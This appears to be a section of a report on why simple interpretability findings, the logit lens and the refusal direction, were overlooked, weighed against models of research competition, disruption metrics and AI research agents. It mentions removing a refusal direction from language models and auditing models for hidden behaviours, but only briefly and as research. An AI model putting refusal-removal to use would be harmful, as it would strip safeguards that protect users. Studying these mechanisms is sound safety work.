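In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days later, Leo Gao (2025) made the strongest case against the change. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was expressing a personal view, argued that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, especially on future models that differ from today's. Gao compared simple tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger displays the program's whole state and can show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

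Gao also denied that ambitious research lacks ways to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, though only in models it had trained to have few connections, not in existing ones. One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is already being pragmatic.

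*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging research by its score on a task rewards whichever method scores best, even if nobody understands the model better as a result. The refusal direction avoids this criticism because the claim behind it leads to a prediction about behaviour that anyone can check. The DeepMind team uses it as an example of good practice for the same reason.

The logit lens fits the recommendations less well. The team advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks and to drop a project if they can't find a task that confirms its insights. A project that took as little work as the lens could probably have met the time limit, but nostalgebraist's post included no such task, and the first serious tests came years later. The team concedes that undirected curiosity may produce the most important discoveries. It argues only that interpretability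 already attracts plenty of people who prefer to work that way.

### Poor judgement or a reasonable bet

It was reasonable to start work on SAEs in 2023. A method that listed everything a model represents would have made most other interpretability research easier, and researchers had to try SAEs to find out whether they could do this. The stronger criticism is that researchers were slow to compare SAEs with simpler methods. Probes and difference in means already existed, and the comparison required ordinary datasets and no new theory. Yet large comparisons appeared only in early 2025, after researchers had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' scores on a measure that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness.

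That was a failure to check a promising method against simpler ones, but researchers had not ignored the simpler ones altogether. Barez and colleagues note that research on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, well before SAEs became popular. The comparisons also give only limited support to the idea that simple methods deserved the effort instead. Difference in means beat SAEs in AxBench, but its steering score was only 0.239 out of 2.

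Predictions that researchers wrote down in 2023 and 2024 would help to settle whether the bet on SAEs was reasonable. If most of them gave SAEs a modest chance of a very large benefit, the bet may have been reasonable despite the disappointing results. If they thought success was nearly certain, they were overconfident. It would also help to know how many simple ideas failed. One success like the refusal direction for every five attempts would suggest that the field missed easy discoveries, while one for every five hundred would not.

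The most informative experiment would be an audit in which several teams look for unknown behaviours with equal time and computing power. One team would use SAEs, and training them would count towards its share of both. The other teams would have only probes, lenses and prompts. If the SAE team regularly found behaviours that the others missed, the effort put into SAEs since 2023 would look better justified than it does now.

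## Theory and large studies of who finds neglected results

A field might leave experiments untried, even ones that need few resources, because its members compete. Economists and philosophers have modelled how researchers divide themselves among problems when each is trying to advance their own career. Other researchers have used large samples to test whether small teams or outsiders find what everyone else misses. None of them studied interpretability, so their results suggest explanations to check against the two cases but can't show that an explanation is correct for either one.

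### Why researchers crowd together

Suppose ten researchers are competing to solve a problem for a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to win, so each expects 10. Another finding is worth 8 and nobody is working on it, but none of the ten will switch to it, because 8 is less than 10. If nine researchers are almost as sure to solve the problem as ten, the tenth researcher's expected 10 comes almost entirely out of the other nine's shares. The field would then lose almost nothing if one of them switched, and it would gain 8.

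Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, put this in general terms. Let $P(m)$ be the probability that $m$ researchers solve a problem worth $z$. Each of them expects

$$\frac{z\,P(m)}{m}$$

while one more researcher adds only $z\,P'(m)$, where $P'(m)$ is how fast the probability is still rising. Extra researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work, so what each one expects is more than what the last one adds. Too many people therefore enter the most rewarding problems and too few enter the others. In a simple version of the model, the best division of researchers produces up to about 20% more value than the division that competition leads to. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the loss can be much larger once researchers can move on from solved problems to new ones.

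This example leaves out how much work each problem takes, and the two findings are puzzling because they took little work. Suppose the race takes a year and the neglected finding takes a week. The race then yields about 0.19 per week and the finding yields 8, so anyone who knew about the finding would pursue it first. The formal model has the same implication, because its "hot" problems include ones that are easy or cheap to solve, and competitors solve those too soon.

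Crowding can therefore explain why people neglected a finding that took little work only if they didn't know its value in advance, but Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that everyone knows the value of each problem. If only one simple idea in fifty works, a week spent on such an idea is worth 0.16 on average, and staying in the race is the better choice again. The break-even rate in this example is about one in 42, but nobody knows the real rate for interpretability.

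Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, describe two ways in which firms choose projects badly. They race towards easy but less valuable projects, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves. A policy to correct this would have to take account of inventions that somebody could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes may fail to redirect research because they reward only completed inventions. Dating the start of a discovery lag involves the same difficulty, since it also requires working out what somebody could have found but hadn't.

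There is some evidence that racing changes what people work on. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, studied drug development during the Covid-19 pandemic and found a distortion away from vaccines. But drug companies knew that a vaccine would be valuable, whereas interpretability researchers who passed over the refusal direction seem to have done so because they thought they already knew the answer.

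### People with different rewards

Competition for credit can also spread people across different methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists seeking the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which are more promising, or build models by guesswork. Chemists who care only about using the best method will all choose X-rays, and they will never find the structure if only model building can reveal it. Chemists who want to win a prize have a reason to try the less popular method, because having fewer people using it may give each one a better chance of winning.

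In one of Kitcher's versions, $n$ people using a method succeed with probability

$$p\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the best chance the method could ever have and $k$ is how quickly extra people help. Take ten chemists, with $k = 1$ and $p$ equal to 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and assume, as Kitcher does, that at most one method will work. If all ten use X-rays, the community succeeds with a probability of 60%. Prize-seekers settle at seven and three, where nobody gains by switching, and the probability rises to 88%. The best division is five and five, which gives 89%. Hopenhayn and Squintani's bias is visible here too, since seven people choose the more promising method when five would be enough, but it costs very little compared with everyone choosing the same one.

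Kitcher also argues that if a method needs several people before it makes progress, someone who switches to it alone gains nothing, so nobody switches. A laboratory head who can move a whole group at once can solve this problem. Neither the logit lens nor the refusal direction needed a group to switch, because one person could have tried either.

These models predict different choices for people whose rewards differ. An experienced researcher expects 10 from the crowded race and stays in it. A beginner competing for the same prize might expect only 3, so a finding worth 8 is more attractive. A hobbyist expects nothing from the race and can work on something that others would value at 1. But the hobbyist also has no reason to choose something others will value, so most hobby projects may produce nothing useful. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that research grants and academic tenure can have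 a similar effect, because they can support work that competition rewards too little.

The logit lens fits the prediction for hobbyists. Nostalgebraist isn't known to have stopped competing with other researchers for any result in order to work on it, and had a reason to use GPT-2 that was unrelated to publishing research.

Arditi and Obeso fit the prediction for beginners less well. They had little to lose, yet they chose the ambitious circuit project and changed course only when the results were disappointing. One can describe this as a response to a fall in the expected reward for continuing, but it takes no economic model to explain why people try something else when their first plan fails.

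### Do small teams disrupt more?

The best-known statistical evidence on this subject concerns team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one with the disruption index:

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

For a paper, $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite it and none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite only the references. If these are 8, 2 and 10, $D$ is 0.3. Wu and colleagues call a paper disruptive if its score is near 1, which means that later papers cite it without its references, and developing if its score is near −1, which means that later papers cite it together with its references.

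Papers' disruption scores fell with each additional author. Among single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten people. The pattern held when Wu and colleagues controlled for who the authors were, so it doesn't arise only because different people join small teams. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their work was recognized later, which seems to fit people who find neglected results.

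Critics think the index itself produces much of the pattern. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper cites one of those references, which increases $N_B$ and $N_R$. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that the effect of team size is very small and changes from negative to positive at eight co-authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original result, finding that it holds after controlling for reference list length, number of citations and date. They also argued that counting only five years of citations can make the relationship look positive, because small teams may wait a decade or more for recognition.

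Both sides returned to the question in October 2026. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the index. Disruption now increased with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, for 30 years or without a limit, so a short citation window can't explain the reversal. However, deleting references also changes which predecessors a paper appears to have. Huang and Xie present their result as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof that adding people makes a paper more disruptive.

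They then proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It was much better than the original index at distinguishing papers recognised as breakthroughs, such as those behind Nobel Prizes, from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new measure scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on six sets of such papers, while the original scored between 0.26 and 0.79.

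Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, object that the new measure makes almost any important paper look disruptive. One of their examples is a paper whose findings won a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. It reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index, as expected for work that extended an earlier discovery, but +0.61 on the new measure. Of the 107 Nobel papers in their sample with negative scores on the original index, 106 had positive scores on the new measure.

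This follows from how the score is calculated. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 20. Even if all 20 works that cite the reference also cite the paper, the pair's score is $(80 - 20)/100 = 0.6$. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score, and a famous paper usually has many such references.

This also weakens the test on breakthroughs. Prize-winning papers tend to be highly cited, so the new measure would rank them highly whether or not they displaced anything. Papers by larger teams also get more citations on average, which could produce at least part of the increase with team size. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list can't explain the measure's success with breakthroughs, but citation counts still could.

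Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references in a set of 9.4 million articles, and found that papers by teams were more likely than papers by single authors to be in the most developing 5%. This supports the claim that large teams develop science, but it doesn't show that small teams disrupt it more, because a group can be over-represented at both ends of a scale, as the Nobel papers are in the same study.

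Even if the dispute were settled, we would learn little about these two findings. Computer science and engineering were the exceptions to the 2019 pattern. Wu and colleagues point out that their database covered only journal articles, while those fields publish mainly at conferences. The refusal paper is a conference paper with seven authors, and the logit lens appeared in a blog post, which such a database would not include. The index could also overstate how disruptive the refusal paper is. A researcher who wrongly believes that it introduced steering vectors may cite it but none of its predecessors, which raises its score.

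### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) tested whether distance from a field helps people solve its problems. They studied 166 problems posted by InnoCentive, which publishes problems from other firms' laboratories and pays for solutions. The problems came from 26 firms whose own staff had failed to solve them. On average, about 240 people looked at the details of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms accepted solutions to 49 problems.

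Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted entries and received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated the problem on a seven-point scale, from inside their own field to outside it. According to the study, each step away from the field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. If that is right, somebody at the far end of the scale had odds about a fifth better than somebody at the near end. The effect is small and imprecisely estimated, with a standard error about half its size. Winners were also about twice as likely as others to answer the survey.

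A randomly chosen outsider wouldn't necessarily do better than a specialist. People were more likely to submit a solution if the problem matched their interests, so an outsider who submitted one anyway may have had an unusually good idea. To correct for this selection, Jeppesen and Lakhani separately modelled the decision to submit, but they couldn't observe how promising each person's idea seemed at first.

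The larger limitation for this report is that the firms had already noticed the problems, described them and decided what would count as a solution. Nobody had offered a prize for finding out what GPT-2's middle layers predict, and most of the difficulty may have been in thinking to ask. The refusal direction is closer to an InnoCentive problem, because Panickssery had already proposed extracting such a direction and anybody could check whether a model still refused.

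Jeppesen and Lakhani distinguish people who are far from a problem's technical field from people who are far from the establishment in their own profession. Nostalgebraist had written a series of posts about OpenAI's models and run a bot on one of them, and so was an outsider only in the second sense. The study used gender as a proxy for this second kind of distance. Women made up 11% of those who submitted solutions and 15% of the winners (nine of 59), and the difference was clearer after statistical controls. This may be evidence about women in science, but it is weak evidence about pseudonymous bloggers.

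Arditi doesn't fit either description well. Arditi was new to interpretability, which is a kind of technical distance, but by the time of the finding had spent months working on refusal with guidance from specialists. Most InnoCentive winners, by contrast, worked without consulting anybody.

### Reviewers and novelty

A field can also lose findings when somebody has the idea but can't get support for it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

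Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so specialists and non-specialists judged proposals of the same average quality. This makes the result about expertise fairly convincing. Random assignment helps less with the result about novelty, because it didn't determine which proposals were novel, and highly novel proposals may have been worse on average.

Both original posts appeared on a forum that publishes without review, so no evaluator could have stopped them. But Kao and colleagues' paper on BERT shows that the academic route was open to at least one version of the idea. Reviewers might not have thought either finding especially novel, because the ingredients were familiar, and could just as easily have rejected both as obvious.

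Nanda's low expectations of the refusal paper resemble the effect of expertise that Boudreau and colleagues found. Specialists may discount a proposal because the result seems predictable or because they can see more of its flaws, and Boudreau and colleagues would have recorded a low score in either case. Nanda supervised the project anyway. Although a low score in a grant competition can prevent an experiment, a low opinion need not prevent one that takes a few days on borrowed computers.

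### Simultaneous discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, which is a reason to care less about who finds things. He thought many discoveries that seem to have had one author would have had more if others hadn't stopped working when they saw the result in print. On this view, the timing of a discovery depends largely on the state of the field, and the individual scientist mostly affects who gets the credit. Merton still allowed for genius, which he described as one great scientist making many discoveries that a number of lesser scientists would each have made separately.

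A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who are close. Suppose that each person in a position to make a finding does so at a constant rate $\lambda$, independently of the others. With $n$ such people, the average wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{n\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.05 per month, one person takes 20 months on average to make the finding, two take 10 and five take 4. Removing the eventual finder delays the finding by one month in a group of five and by ten months in a group of two. If the group had only one member, nobody makes the finding.

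For the refusal direction, the group seems to have been fairly large, since Zou's, Panickssery's and Zheng's teams each lacked little more than the removal test. People also took up the method quickly after the April post, which suggests that many had the necessary skills and an interest in the result. If Arditi's team had kept working on the circuit, someone else would probably have run the test within months.

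There is less evidence that many people were close to finding the logit lens than the refusal direction. Kao and colleagues had come close, but hardly any forum posts linked to the lens in its first year. If so few people took it up once it was public, few were probably about to find it themselves. By this reasoning, the logit lens would have been delayed longer without nostalgebraist than the refusal direction would have been without Arditi. The inference is weak because forum links wouldn't show academics who may have been working on the same thing, and because interpretability had many more researchers in 2024 than in 2020.

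Near misses are awkward evidence for Merton's argument because whether two people made the same discovery depends on how it is defined. Kao and colleagues also discovered the logit lens if it is defined as an operation, but as far as anyone knows, only nostalgebraist made the observation about how GPT-2 makes predictions.

The ingredients of the Jacobian lens were public for almost three years, but only its finders, who were at a large lab, are known to have combined them. If a lack of rivals means that the finders mattered, they mattered more for the Jacobian lens than for the logit lens or the refusal direction.

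### Explanations that fit equally well

Several features of the two cases could explain why these people made these findings. Each has a rival that fits the same facts.

| Possible cause | Case | Evidence for it | What fits equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's freedom | Logit lens | No known employer, deadline or grant | Practical experience with GPT-2 from running the bot |
| A beginner with little to lose | Refusal direction | Arditi was new to interpretability | A mentor who already believed in single directions |
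| A stalled project | Refusal direction | The team turned to a direction after the circuit disappointed it | What the team learned from the circuit, including its first refusal direction |
| Open weights | Both | Outsiders could not have done the work without them | Growing interest in language models, which brought in more people |
| A forum without review | Both | Both findings first appeared there | Preprints, which also appear without review |

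Open weights are the only cause on this list that outsiders clearly needed. Everyone got the weights at the same time, though, so access explains when outsiders could start but not which of them succeeded. It also doesn't explain why the companies, which had their own models earlier, didn't publish either finding first.

If the rival explanation is right, engineers who work with a model's internals every day should make findings like the logit lens whether or not they are free to choose their projects. One could check this by looking at who made other simple observations about GPT-2. If most came from people who were building something with the model, experience would look more important than freedom.

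Records from training programmes such as MATS, where some projects must stall, could help explain how the refusal direction was found. If stalled projects often produce a simple and useful result, the setback itself probably helps, perhaps by making people willing to try something less impressive. If they usually produce nothing, Arditi's team either had a better fallback than most or was lucky. The team's setback may not have been typical, because the partial circuit gave the team reasons to expect a direction to work.

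The forum probably affected whether the findings became public more than whether anybody made them. A hobbyist without a place to post might have kept the plots private, and a company employee who made the same plots might not have been allowed to share them. Comparing published findings therefore can't show whether one group notices more than another or only publishes more of what it notices.

### Agents that choose their own ideas

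Experiments with AI systems can separate having an idea from carrying it out, which is hard with human careers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this for research on language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or the model and spent over 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', which eliminated the model's earlier lead.

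So ideas that looked novel on paper often turned out to be worse when somebody tried them, and the reviewers hadn't predicted this. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and models have improved a lot since, so the size of the gap is out of date. The method is still useful because it gives different people's ideas the same chance of being carried out competently.

In *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a system chose hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The team submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The system made its finding within a topic that the workshop had set, and people helped decide which of its results were worth showing by choosing the three papers.

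The agents described elsewhere in this report had even less to notice for themselves. The coding agent that reproduced the Jacobian lens had Anthropic's paper to follow. The investigator in *AuditBench* came closer to discovery, because it had to guess what was wrong with each model. But it knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, whereas nostalgebraist had no assurance that there was anything to find in the middle layers of GPT-2.

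For a direct test, an experimenter could give an agent a model without a research question and see whether it found anything that researchers later used. The two findings can't serve as targets for current agents because the agents' training data very probably includes both posts. The experimenter would need an agent trained only on text from before August 2020, or a finding that nobody had yet published.

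Agents may reduce neglect even if they aren't especially good at noticing. In the example of the race, a simple idea that takes a week to test is worth trying only if at least one in 42 such ideas works. If an agent does the testing and the researcher spends one hour of a 40-hour week on it, the break-even rate drops to about one in 1,700. Researchers could then reasonably try many ideas they had little reason to believe in. A person or system would still have to look through the output and recognise the result that mattered.
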